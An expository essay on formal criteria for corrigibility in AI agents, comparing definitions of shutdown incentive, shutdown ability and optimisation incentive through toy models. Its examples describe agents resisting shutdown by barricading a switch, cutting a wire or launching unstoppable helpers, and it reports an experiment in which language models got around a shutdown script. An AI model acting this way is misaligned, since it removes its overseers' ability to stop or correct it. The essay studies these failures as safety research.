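# Formal criteria for corrigibility in AI agents: shutdown incentive, shutdown ability and optimisation incentive

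## Background: the shutdown problem and the notation

An AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, is corrigible if it accepts outside correction and does not undermine it. The correction may be a repair, a change of objective or an order to stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and studied it through its simplest case, a button that people press to tell the agent to shut down. Researchers have since used "shutdown problem" to mean the task of designing an agent that shuts down when people tell it to, leaves them free to give that instruction, and otherwise does useful work.

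Most software doesn't pose this problem. *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information that people could switch it off and no way to stop them, so whether it runs depends only on them. According to Soares and colleagues, the problem starts with agents general enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. Such an agent needs a reason not to do these things, because by default it has an incentive to do them.

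### Why a maximising agent has a reason to stay on

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that satisfy the objective better. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does at each decision, given what it has observed so far. Because the world is uncertain, a policy can lead to different outcomes. Its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome under that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

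Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers in a day. It delivers 100 if it runs all day and 50 if its operators stop it at noon, which they do with probability 0.2. If the robot just works, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. It could instead spend part of the morning barricading the control room so that nobody can reach the switch. It would then deliver five fewer parcels but run all day, for a utility of 95. Barricading the room is therefore optimal, and would be whenever it reduced deliveries by fewer than ten parcels. The robot has this incentive even though its utility function has no term for survival or the switch. Any utility that accumulates while the agent runs would give the same ranking, provided that barricading reduces it by less than the expected loss from shutdown.

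Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the general version of this argument. He called self-preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning covers changes of objective. An agent that maximises parcels will judge a proposal to change its objective by how many parcels would result, and will usually rate it poorly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates the point for current AI models: developers patch rare faults after release, which works only as long as the models accept modification or cannot resist it.

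*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The paper uses Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. For example, suppose an agent chooses which of four states to end up in, one of them "off", and only its long-run average reward counts. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, "off" has the highest reward one time in four, so the optimal policy avoids it three times in four. This reflects a symmetry in the reward functions. If a function favours "off", swapping the reward of "off" with that of another end state produces one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that symmetries of this kind exist in many environments where the agent can be shut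 down or destroyed, and that most reward functions in those environments favour keeping options open. The theorem is about optimal policies, and "most" refers to the reward functions one could write down rather than the objectives that developers actually produce.

The default has exceptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that knows its estimate of utility may be wrong. If a human's decision to switch it off is evidence that its plan was bad, allowing the switch-off can score higher than preventing it. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction while it learns what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether its programmers gave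 it the right goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because robbery would damage his other goals. An agent whose objective also gives weight to what people want might likewise do best by shutting down. The default argument therefore needs a premise about everything in the objective, and it is not enough that shutdown would hinder some goal. This seems right as a limit on predictions about real systems, but it is less helpful to a designer, who would have to know that the objective already gives people's wishes the right weight and would then have much less need for a shutdown button.

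### The two lists in Soares and colleagues

Soares and colleagues began with an informal description. A corrigible agent, in their account, has at least these four marks:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
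4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system as the system modifies itself or creates new ones. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

For the formal treatment they narrowed the subject to the button and assumed two utility functions. The ordinary utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may contain errors. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards stopping. The task is to combine the two into a single objective for the agent, and that objective should meet five desiderata:

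1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is another process or system that the agent creates or delegates work to.)
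5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The formal list is narrower than the informal one. It has no separate item for repair, and it covers deception only where that affects whether someone presses the button. It also bars the agent from causing the button to be pressed, because Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that scores very highly when shut down and cannot reach its own button. Such an agent could do best by behaving so badly that its programmers rush to press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing the press from his version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

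Making every subagent stoppable also conflicts with maximising U_N when the agent is not being shut down, because it takes time and computing power but adds nothing to U_N. Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should devote to this and left the question open. They noted that "whatever it takes" is a bad answer, because an agent might then pour resources into repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down. They found no objective that meets all five desiderata. Their main candidate, utility indifference, compensates the agent for what it loses by shutdown, but it does not ensure that subagents also shut down, among other failings. Their list combines three criteria that the later analysis separates: whether the agent prefers to stop, whether it still can, and whether it does its ordinary job in the meantime.

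### The timeline

In the formal model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, kept that order and added two quantities, one for whether shutdown actually happens and one for what the outcome is worth to the human. Their running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it.

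| Symbol | What it stands for | In the chat-bot example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | The agent's first action, before the instruction | How the bot steers the conversation |
| H | The instruction: H=0 means shut down, H=1 means carry on | Whether the user asks it to stop |
| D2 | The agent's second action, after the instruction | Whether the bot complies or opens a new chat window |
| S | The shutdown event: S=0 means the agent and everything it has set running have stopped | Whether every window and process is in fact closed |
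| U | Human utility | What the conversation was worth to this user |

Influence runs from D1 to H to D2 to S to U, but it can also skip steps. For example, the first action can affect shutdown directly. Soares and colleagues used U for the combined objective that the agent maximises, whereas Carey and Everitt used it for the human's utility, which may be different. Below, U always means the human's utility and V means the agent's objective.

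An agent that maximises V can work backwards through the timeline. Once it has taken a first action a1 and received an instruction h, it picks the second action with the highest V. Call that action a2*(a1, h). Looking ahead from the start, it picks the first action with the highest value of

Σ p(h ; a1) · V(a1, h, a2*(a1, h)),

where the sum runs over the two possible instructions and p(h ; a1) is the probability of instruction h if the agent takes action a1. The delivery robot did this sum when it compared 90 parcels with 95. Barricading the control room lowered V slightly in the case where it keeps running, and more than made up for that by changing p(H=0 ; a1) from 0.2 to 0. Incentives to prevent or cause the instruction enter through this factor, and if D1 could not affect H the factor would be a constant.

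Separating S from D2 matters just as much, because an agent may choose to stop and yet not be stopped. Soares and colleagues use a simpler setup in their simplest model, where shutdown is one of the actions available at D2. If the chat bot spent the early conversation launching copies of itself on other servers, and those copies ignore instructions, then closing its own window at D2 leaves S=1, because no choice at D2 can undo what it did at D1. Conversely, if a person pulls the plug on a robot that chose to carry on at D2, then S=0. Henrik Aslund, replying to a reader's questions online, drew the distinction by calling the button a communication link and shutdown a state. An agent can get the message without shutting down, or shut down without getting it.

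S=0 is hard to define for any agent with work in progress. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the site would keep parts of the agent running for days. The formal models assume that someone has already decided what counts as S=0.

### Observing an instruction and setting it

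Several later definitions use the expression do(H=0), which means that H is set to 0 by an intervention. Unlike observing that H=0, this gives no evidence about the causes of H. For example, suppose it rains on 30% of nights. The grass is always wet in the morning after rain, and after a dry night it is wet 10% of the time, from dew. If you see wet grass, the probability that it rained is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81%. If you instead wet the grass yourself with a hose, the probability that it rained is still 30%.

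In a structural causal model, each variable has a function that computes it from its causes. In the standard definition, given in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on its causes but still affects other variables. So do(H=0) means that the shutdown instruction arrives regardless of its usual causes, while the agent and the rest of the world respond as they normally do.

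Suppose a chat bot never reads the instruction and shuts down only when the user sounds annoyed. Users are annoyed 20% of the time and ask for shutdown exactly when they are annoyed. In the logs, the bot stopped every time H was 0, so P(S=0 | H=0) = 1. Under do(H=0), the instruction is set from outside, so every user asks for shutdown, including the contented ones. The bot still stops only for the annoyed users, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 0.2.

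Another bot might charm every user so thoroughly at D1 that nobody ever asks it to stop, so it never disobeys an instruction to stop. Carey and Everitt call this obedience "on distribution", P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, and use "obedience" alone for the stronger condition P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. The stronger condition also covers a user who changes their mind for a reason the agent did not foresee, which is roughly the situation a shutdown button is meant for.

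### What "incentive" means

In this literature, an agent has an incentive to take an action if that action scores best on the agent's objective, given the options and the probabilities. The delivery robot had an incentive to barricade the control room because doing so scored 95 rather than 90, and one could calculate this before anybody built the robot.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues made the idea precise for single decisions. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention do(X=x) would change its decision, and there is a response incentive on X if all optimal policies respond to X. The definition requires all of them to respond because there can be ties. If stopping and continuing score the same, some optimal policies stop on instruction and others ignore it, so the objective gives no incentive either way. They also defined an instrumental control incentive on X, which exists when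 the agent's decision can affect its utility through X. Roughly, a designer wants a response incentive on H at D2 and no instrumental control incentive on H at D1.

A response incentive alone does not ensure that an agent follows instructions, because an agent that does the opposite of every instruction is also responding to them. In a later post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues concede that a causal graph can only show whether an agent has an incentive to respond. Whether the response is appropriate depends on the numerical values attached to the graph.

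An agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without fearing it or experiencing anything at all. Thornley says that readers who object to describing artificial agents as "wanting" things can read "wants" as "acts like it wants", in the way that MuZero acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent.

An agent's behaviour also doesn't always reveal its incentives. An agent with an incentive to resist shutdown may not resist, either because it lacks the means or because it is a trained system that maximises its objective only roughly. An agent may also resist when its objective gives it no reason to. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that is hard to interpret for this reason. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable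 models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded, got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when they were told either how to shut themselves down or the reason for the request. I think confusion about what the user wanted explains these results at least as well as an objective that ranks staying on above stopping, so the resistance doesn't settle what incentive the models had.

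Carey and Everitt chose behavioural definitions partly because a tester can check behaviour without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that it maximises anything. Soares and colleagues worked with incentives because penalising bad actions can leave the agent's incentive to resist in place. If designers penalised deception, blocking the button and every other bad action they could think of, the agent would do best by finding an action they hadn't listed. Soares and colleagues compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the agent never starts looking for a way round the button.

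## The three criteria and why none implies another

Most proposals for corrigibility try to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Aslund and Carey (2019), in *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation*, asked what part of the problem would remain if the agent could not interfere. Such an agent cannot press the button, guard it, or influence the people who decide whether to press it. In the notation of the timeline, this means the probability p(H=0 ; a1) is the same for every first action a1.

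Under this assumption, the delivery robot's operators stop it at noon with probability 0.2 whatever it does, so barricading the control room would only use up time in which it could deliver five parcels. But the robot could spend the same time cutting the wire between the switch and its motors. The operators would still flip the switch as often, but the robot would keep delivering, for 95 parcels instead of an average of 90. So an agent that can't influence whether it is told to stop can still influence whether the instruction works. Even if the robot leaves the wire alone, it may have no reason to stop when it receives the signal.

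The assumption fits few real overseers, because people usually decide whether to stop a system by watching what it does. It is still useful because it separates the problem of getting an honest instruction from the problem of making that instruction work, which are easily confused.

### Statement of the criteria

Aslund and Carey thought three criteria would remain. They defined the shutdown utility U_S to be higher if shutdown occurs than if it doesn't. Their criteria map onto the timeline as follows.

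| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown incentive | Once someone has pressed the button, the agent favours policies that score higher on U_S | a2*(a1, 0) maximises U_S(a1, 0, a2) |
| Shutdown ability | Once someone has pressed the button, some policy still scores highly on U_S | For some a2, P(S=0 ; a1, do(H=0), a2) = 1 |
| Optimisation incentive | If nobody presses the button, the agent favours policies that score higher on U_N | a1 and a2*(a1, 1) together maximise U_N(a1, 1, a2) |

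The shutdown incentive is a comparison between second actions, and even the best of them may fail to bring about shutdown. Shutdown ability depends on the situation the first action leaves, and its definition doesn't include the agent's objective V. The optimisation incentive covers both actions, which causes problems later on.

In their original wording, Aslund and Carey treated ability as a matter of degree, since a given first action may make a shutdown more or less likely to succeed. A designer could therefore ask for a probability of 0.99 rather than 1. They also wrote that the agent should optimise a "default value function" when nobody presses the button. They described this as some function that takes U_N as one of its arguments, so it need not be U_N itself. The strict formula in the table is the simplest case, and they spend most of their post arguing that it is inadequate.

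### What happens to the five desiderata

The shutdown incentive corresponds to Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. Their rule about subagents comes under shutdown ability, and their requirement that the agent otherwise maximise U_N becomes the optimisation incentive. Their bans on preventing the press and on causing it are no longer needed, because none of the agent's actions changes the probability of a press.

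The criteria match the formal desiderata only loosely in places. Shutdown ability covers more than subagents, since the robot that cuts its own wire can no longer be stopped even though it has built nothing. In a footnote, Aslund and Carey instead matched their criteria to the informal list of four marks. They put both repairing safety measures and keeping subagents corrigible under shutdown ability, and so included repair, which the formal desiderata had left out. They treated non-manipulation as solved, although an agent with no influence over the button could still deceive people about other things.

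In another respect, shutdown ability is weaker than the rule about subagents. Soares and colleagues wanted the objective itself to discourage the agent from building anything that ignores shutdown commands, whereas shutdown ability holds whenever a way to stop exists, for whatever reason. An agent that cannot start new processes has shutdown ability by default, even if its objective would favour starting many of them, and may lose that ability if someone gives it a cloud computing account.

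Later statements of the shutdown problem tend to combine ability and incentive in one condition. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off by activating a shutdown mechanism, the agent neither blocks nor forces the activation, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. The first requirement covers both the agent's willingness to shut down and its ability to do so, while the second is one that Aslund and Carey assumed was met. Thorstad explicitly excludes repair and the preservation of safety measures from his version of the problem. He also defines the problem relative to specified circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones. A crane with a load in the air is an obvious candidate for an exception. The three criteria don't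 provide for exceptions, so any exceptions have to go into the definition of U_S.

### Five agents and one helper

An invented example shows how an agent can meet some of the criteria without meeting others. An agent does paid work, and U_N is the amount it earns. At D1 it can launch a helper, a second process that nobody can stop once it is running. If the agent is told to carry on, it earns 12 with the helper and 10 without it. It earns 0 if everything shuts down, and 2 if the main process stops but the helper keeps running. The instruction to stop arrives with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does.

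U_S is minus the number of processes still running after an instruction to stop. Full shutdown scores 0, one running process scores −1 and two score −2.

Five agents face this choice:

- The maximiser pursues U_N under every instruction. It launches the helper and keeps working when told to stop.
- The half-stopper launches the helper, works when told to carry on, and stops its main process when told to stop.
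- The fenced worker also pursues U_N under every instruction, but its developers have removed the option of launching the helper. It keeps working when told to stop.
- The quitter pursues U_S under every instruction. It launches nothing and stops at once.
- The stoppable worker could launch the helper but doesn't. It stops when told to and otherwise works.

| Agent | Earns if told to carry on | Earns if told to stop | Average | Shutdown incentive | Shutdown ability | Optimisation incentive |
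| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximiser | 12 | 12 | 12 | No | No | Yes |
| Half-stopper | 12 | 2 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fenced worker | 10 | 10 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes, given its options |
| Quitter | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stoppable worker | 10 | 0 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Disputed: 10 of a possible 12 |

The half-stopper, the fenced worker and the quitter each meet two of the three criteria, and each fails a different one. So no two criteria together imply the third, and therefore no single criterion implies another.

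The half-stopper makes the right choice at D2, but by then no choice is good enough. A tester who watched only the main process would see it exit on every instruction and would pass the agent. If U_S were all-or-nothing, with one value for full shutdown and a lower one for anything else, every second action would score the same once the helper was running. The agent would then have no incentive to stop its main process or to keep it running. Defining U_S by counting processes breaks the tie. The simplest model by Soares and colleagues has a related problem, because its U_S depends only on the final action and would give the half-stopper the full score. When they allowed for subagents, they made U_S depend on the first action too, so that building a successor that nobody can stop would lower the score.

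The fenced worker has the opposite fault. It could end everything it is doing with one command, but it never gives that command because continuing to work earns 10 and stopping earns 0. Its developers removed an option at D1 but left its objective unchanged. In practice, the missing incentive might be tolerable for a while, because people may be able to stop a process that won't stop itself. This holds only as long as the developers have thought of every option they need to remove.

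The quitter meets both shutdown criteria but does no useful work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts itself down as soon as it can as "fairly safe" but "not very useful". This is also a safety problem, because a developer who needs work done and can choose only between the quitter and the maximiser may well choose the maximiser. The quitter also shows that an agent can meet the shutdown incentive without responding to the instruction. It stops when told to, but it would have stopped anyway, so it has no response incentive on H. Only the shutdown incentive and the optimisation incentive together require the agent's behaviour to depend on the instruction.

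The same paper works with a broader class of agents that shut down eventually. Under its definition, an agent that ignores an order on Wednesday and switches itself off on Friday does not count as resisting shutdown. That agent fails the shutdown incentive criterion on Wednesday, when the order came. The paper's standard is looser than the shutdown incentive criterion, and there is a reason for this, since an agent that is certain to stop at some point can do only a limited amount.

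Carey and Everitt's obedience, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, tests willingness and means together. The quitter and the stoppable worker score 1 on it. The maximiser, the half-stopper and the fenced worker all score 0, although each needs a different repair. The fenced worker needs a new objective. The half-stopper already stops what it can, but needs to act differently before the instruction arrives. The maximiser needs both changes. Obedience is the right final check, because people care whether the agent has stopped, but a designer can learn little from a score of 0 about which repair the agent needs.

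Anyone who selects agents by their average earnings will pass over the stoppable worker. It averages 8, which is less than either the half-stopper or the fenced worker, and 4 less than the maximiser. Half of that gap comes from doing without the helper. The other half comes from stopping when told to, which loses the agent 10 units one time in five. This second loss should not count against the agent, because the instruction is meant to end the work. The optimisation incentive therefore covers only what the agent earns when told to carry on. It is not obvious how to treat the 2 units lost by doing without the helper.

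### Why earning the full 12 rules out shutdown ability

If the optimisation incentive means earning the most that U_N allows when nobody says stop, the stoppable worker fails it, as would any other agent that can be stopped. Earning 12 requires the helper, and S=0 can't be reached once the helper is running. Changing the objective can't fix this, because the available actions offer no way to earn 12 and keep S=0 reachable.

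The conflict arises because the agent must decide at D1 whether to launch the helper, before it knows what the instruction will be, so the same decision applies in both cases. If it could wait for the instruction and launch the helper only when told to carry on, it would earn 12 in that case and shut down completely in the other.

Waiting for an instruction before launching the helper works only if no further instruction can follow. Carey and Everitt treat their single instruction as a snapshot of a longer process, in which D1 stands for all the decisions made so far. If people may stop the agent on any day, launching the helper is never safe, because a helper launched after Monday's go-ahead would still be running when an order to stop arrived on Tuesday.

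Soares and colleagues described a more realistic case, in which an agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would slightly reduce U_N. They proved that an agent with their utility-indifference objective would not accept even the smallest such reduction. Suppose one first action is better than another by ε on U_N if nobody presses the button, but worse by δ on U_S if somebody does. The agent takes that action however small ε is and however large δ is. In the helper example, the result would be the same if the helper added a hundredth of a unit instead of 2.

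Soares and colleagues pointed out that any agent that acts precisely as a U_N maximiser before anyone presses the button must behave this way, because a true U_N maximiser would also take the extra ε. They concluded that the requirement to match a U_N maximiser until then was "in direct opposition" to their rule about subagents.

The size of the conflict depends on how much the agent must give up to stay stoppable. Suppose the agent could also launch a helper with a working off switch, and the switch slightly reduced the agent's earnings, to 11.5 in total. The most it could earn while remaining stoppable would rise from 10 to 11.5, and the conflict would shrink from 2 units to 0.5. An agent can therefore delegate and remain stoppable, and the less an off switch reduces its earnings, the smaller the gap, whatever its objective.

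Even if adding the switch did not lower the total, a strict U_N maximiser would have no reason to prefer the helper with the switch, because both helpers would bring the total to 12. The criteria would be compatible, but the agent would meet the shutdown ability criterion only by chance.

### Two readings of the optimisation incentive

One response is to keep the strict reading and accept that an agent cannot always meet all three criteria. The other is to weaken the optimisation incentive, so that the agent only has to match the best policy that keeps shutdown possible. In the example, that policy earns 10, and the stoppable worker then meets all three criteria.

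The weaker version of the optimisation incentive works better as a minimum score. When told to carry on, the agent must score at least as high on U_N as the best policy that keeps shutdown possible. If the criterion instead required the agent to choose one of the policies that keep shutdown possible, meeting it would guarantee shutdown ability, and the criteria would no longer be independent. The maximiser and the half-stopper both score 12, which meets the minimum, but they still fail on shutdown ability.

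#### The case for the strict reading

The usual wording favours this reading. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases the five desiderata as requiring the agent to behave as a "normal maximizer" of U_N in the absence of shutdown, and a normal maximiser would launch the helper. The version in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses the word "effectively", which makes it loose enough to fit either reading.

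A better argument for the strict reading is that it shows how much performance an agent gives up to remain stoppable. Suppose that remaining stoppable meant losing 11 of 12 units. An agent that earned 1 would fully satisfy the floor, and the verdict would not show that it was nearly as useless as the quitter. The strict reading measures every agent against the same 12. Developers under commercial pressure will make that comparison anyway, since their competitors may not have accepted the restriction. Partly for this reason, *Corrigibility Transformation* sets out to build a corrigible version of nearly any goal without sacrificing performance. It argues that earlier work had not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Its aim is consistent with the strict reading when an agent can stay stoppable without losing performance. No method could achieve that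 aim in the helper example, because every policy that keeps shutdown possible earns at most 10.

The strict reading is also easier to apply because its maximum depends only on U_N. Finding the floor requires working out which policies keep shutdown possible, and that requires a settled definition of S=0.

#### The case for the floor

Soares and colleagues called U_N "untrusted", and the helper's extra 2 units are measured by U_N. If U_N is right, the stoppable worker loses something real by forgoing them. If U_N is wrong, those units may be worth nothing, and the agent has given up the means of correcting the mistake to get them.

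Aslund and Carey developed this into their main argument. They began with an agent that maximises the sum of its expected U_N, supposing nobody presses the button, and its expected U_S, supposing somebody does. This agent puts some value on being able to stop. Suppose full shutdown is worth 100 to it, and some first action would make shutdown impossible. The agent avoids that action as long as it adds less than 100 to U_N. But if a bug in U_N credits the action with an extra 1,000, the agent takes it, and nobody can then stop the agent to fix the bug. Raising the value of shutdown to 10,000 protects against this bug but not against one that adds 20,000. If U_N has no upper bound, no shutdown value is high enough to cover every possible error.

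They argued only that nothing rules out such a bug, not that it is likely. The argument is strongest against the strict reading, under which the agent gives no weight to shutdown ability when choosing its first action. The button is meant for cases where U_N has a large error, and in those cases a U_N maximiser has most to gain by making the button useless.

Their remedy ranks the two goals. The agent first discards every action whose score on U_S, assuming the button is pressed, falls below a threshold θ. It then picks the remaining action with the highest U_N. No error in U_N, however large, can bring back a discarded action. Aslund and Carey called the resulting standard a "robust" optimisation incentive, and it is close to the floor described above, with θ setting how probable shutdown must be to count as possible. Carey and Everitt later proposed an algorithm of the same form, which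 maximises reward among the policies that meet their conditions for human control. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also moves in this direction, despite its wording, because its design ranks safety terms above the task reward. An agent built that way cannot be a normal maximiser of U_N where the two conflict.

In an appendix, Aslund and Carey showed that a sum can also work if U_N is bounded. Let U_N lie between 0 and 1, and let a successful shutdown add c to the agent's utility. The agent can gain at most 1 from U_N, and lowering the probability of a successful shutdown by more than 1/c loses it more than 1, so it will never do that. With c = 1,000, the action it chooses has a probability of successful shutdown within 0.001 of the highest available.

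The two remedies differ once the agent is already safe enough. With c = 1,000, raising the probability of shutdown by a further 0.0001 is worth a tenth of the entire range of U_N, so the agent may spend most of its effort checking and rechecking its off switch. Soares and colleagues saw this fault in telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what. A threshold avoids it, because an action gets no extra credit for exceeding θ by a wider margin. But if every action that clears the threshold is poor for U_N, the agent does poorly on U_N. Aslund and Carey accepted this, holding that the agent should satisfy the threshold even if no resources remain for U_N.

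#### What the helper is worth to the human

Neither reading is always better for the human. Suppose that the instruction to stop arrives only when the work has gone wrong, which happens one time in five, and that a helper left running in those cases does harm worth h to the human. Assume also that when the work goes well, it is worth to the human what it earns. The stoppable worker is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and the half-stopper is worth 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × h, or 9.6 − 0.2h. The two are equal at h = 8. If a runaway helper does less harm than that, the human is better off with the half-stopper than with an agent held to the floor and to shutdown ability. If it does more, the human is better off with the stoppable worker.

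A designer who knew h could write it into the objective and would hardly need the criteria. The case for putting shutdown ability first assumes that h is unknown and that the possible harms are much larger than the possible gains. Both assumptions seem reasonable for capable agents with open-ended tasks, but not for a script that sends out invoices. The floor is the better choice for stating the criteria, because it gives three conditions that one agent can satisfy together. The gap between the floor and the strict maximum, here 2 units, is still worth stating beside the verdict, because a developer will be tempted not to give up that value.

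How much an agent gives up to stay correctable also depends on the kind of correction it has to stay ready for. *Corrigibility Transformation* treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. Aslund and Carey gave a reason to start with this case, which is that preparing to shut down takes a limited amount of effort, while preparing to pursue some other goal well may take an unlimited amount. An agent that had to be ready to switch to making steel could always prepare better by stockpiling more ore and building another furnace. If it had to put that readiness first, it might never do its present job.

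## Shutdown incentive: whether the agent prefers to stop when told

The shutdown incentive depends on one comparison, which the agent makes at D2, after the instruction has arrived. Suppose the agent can then either stop, which brings about S=0, or continue. After a first action a1 and the instruction H=0, it has the incentive if

V(a1, 0, stop) > V(a1, 0, continue).

The inequality doesn't depend on which instruction the agent would rather receive. An agent may score higher when nobody tells it to stop, but still do better by stopping than by continuing once somebody does. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks.

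### Stopping without preferring to

Developers can make an agent stop without giving it a reason to, by hard-coding a rule, "if H=0, stop", that overrides whatever the agent would have chosen at D2. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and stopping is worth 0. With the rule, the agent stops whenever it is told to, but continuing still scores 10 units higher under its objective. If the instruction arrives with probability 0.2, the rule lowers the agent's expected score by 2, so at D1 the agent would give up as much as 2 units to remove the rule. An agent with the shutdown incentive would give up nothing to remove it, because it would stop anyway.

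An agent can also stop in every situation that actually arises but be one that would ignore the instruction in a situation that doesn't. The chat bot that stops only for annoyed users is obedient on distribution but not under do(H=0). As long as only annoyed users ask it to stop, it has the same expected utility as a bot that stops on every instruction, because an instruction from a contented user has probability zero.

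Drills would remove the tie. Suppose testers ask the bot to stop in one in a thousand conversations with contented users. If the objective rewards stopping, a bot that responds only to annoyance fails in those conversations and is no longer optimal. An exact maximiser would therefore not choose that policy, but so rare a loss may have little effect on a system that learns from a limited number of examples. Drills matter less for an agent that compares stopping with continuing each time it receives an instruction, because the inequality applies to whatever instruction it receives, however unlikely that instruction was beforehand.

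Carey and Everitt insist on obedience under do(H=0) because occasional disobedience, even outside the usual distribution, could leave the human worse off for having failed to control the agent.

### A penalty for carrying on

The simplest way to give an agent this incentive is to penalise it for failing to stop. Carey and Everitt analyse a shutdown utility U_S that is 0 if S=0 and −k if S≠0, where k is a positive number. The agent's objective is U_N if the human said carry on and U_S if the human said stop. If the agent is certain it heard "stop", any positive k is enough, because stopping scores 0 and continuing scores −k. U_N does not affect this choice at D2, even if a bug assigns a very large U_N to continuing.

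Certainty is a lot to ask, though. A message may arrive garbled, or come from somebody with no authority to send it. As Carey and Everitt note for one such design, the agent at D2 maximises a mixture of U_N and U_S, weighted by its beliefs about which instruction the human gave. Let p be its probability that the human said stop, and suppose that continuing would earn 10 if the human did not. Continuing then has an expected score of 10(1−p) − kp, while stopping scores 0 either way. The agent stops only if

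k > 10(1−p)/p.

| Probability p that the human said stop | k must exceed | False alarms for each real instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | about 1.1 | about 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 99 |

The threshold is ten times the number of false alarms per real instruction. An agent that stops on evidence as weak as p = 0.01 gives up 10 units on each of 99 false alarms to obey one real instruction. So k is the amount of ordinary utility the agent will give up to avoid ignoring one instruction.

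A very large k therefore makes the agent stop at faint noises. Suppose the agent expects an instruction to stop in one minute out of a thousand, and then hears a muffled sound that is ten times as likely if somebody has just said stop. The probability that somebody has said it rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. The agent carries on if k = 500 but stops if k = 5,000, even though 99 times in 100 nobody has said anything. If k = 1,000,000, it stops whenever p is above about one in 100,000. An agent could reasonably assign that much probability to having missed a message, even in complete silence, so it would shut down as soon as it was switched on.

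The 10 in the formula stands for the agent's expected gain from continuing, so an error in U_N matters again once the agent is unsure of the instruction. If an agent is 99.9% sure it heard "stop", but its faulty U_N assigns a million units to continuing, it stops only if k exceeds about 1,001. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, some k makes their penalised designs shut down as they should. The designer still has to find that k, which depends on gains and doubts that are hard to foresee.

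The problem is easier if the agent can ask "did you say stop?" At p = 0.01, asking and then acting on a truthful answer has an expected score of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so an agent with a huge k would rather ask than stop, as long as asking lowers its score by less than 9.9. Asking prevents most false alarms but delays every real shutdown by the length of the exchange, and the agent isn't penalised for that delay if the penalty depends only on whether it eventually stops.

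### An incentive from uncertainty about what the human wants

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a robot a reason to accept shutdown without using a penalty. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, which it does not know exactly. The robot is considering an action worth U_a to the human, where U_a may be negative. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

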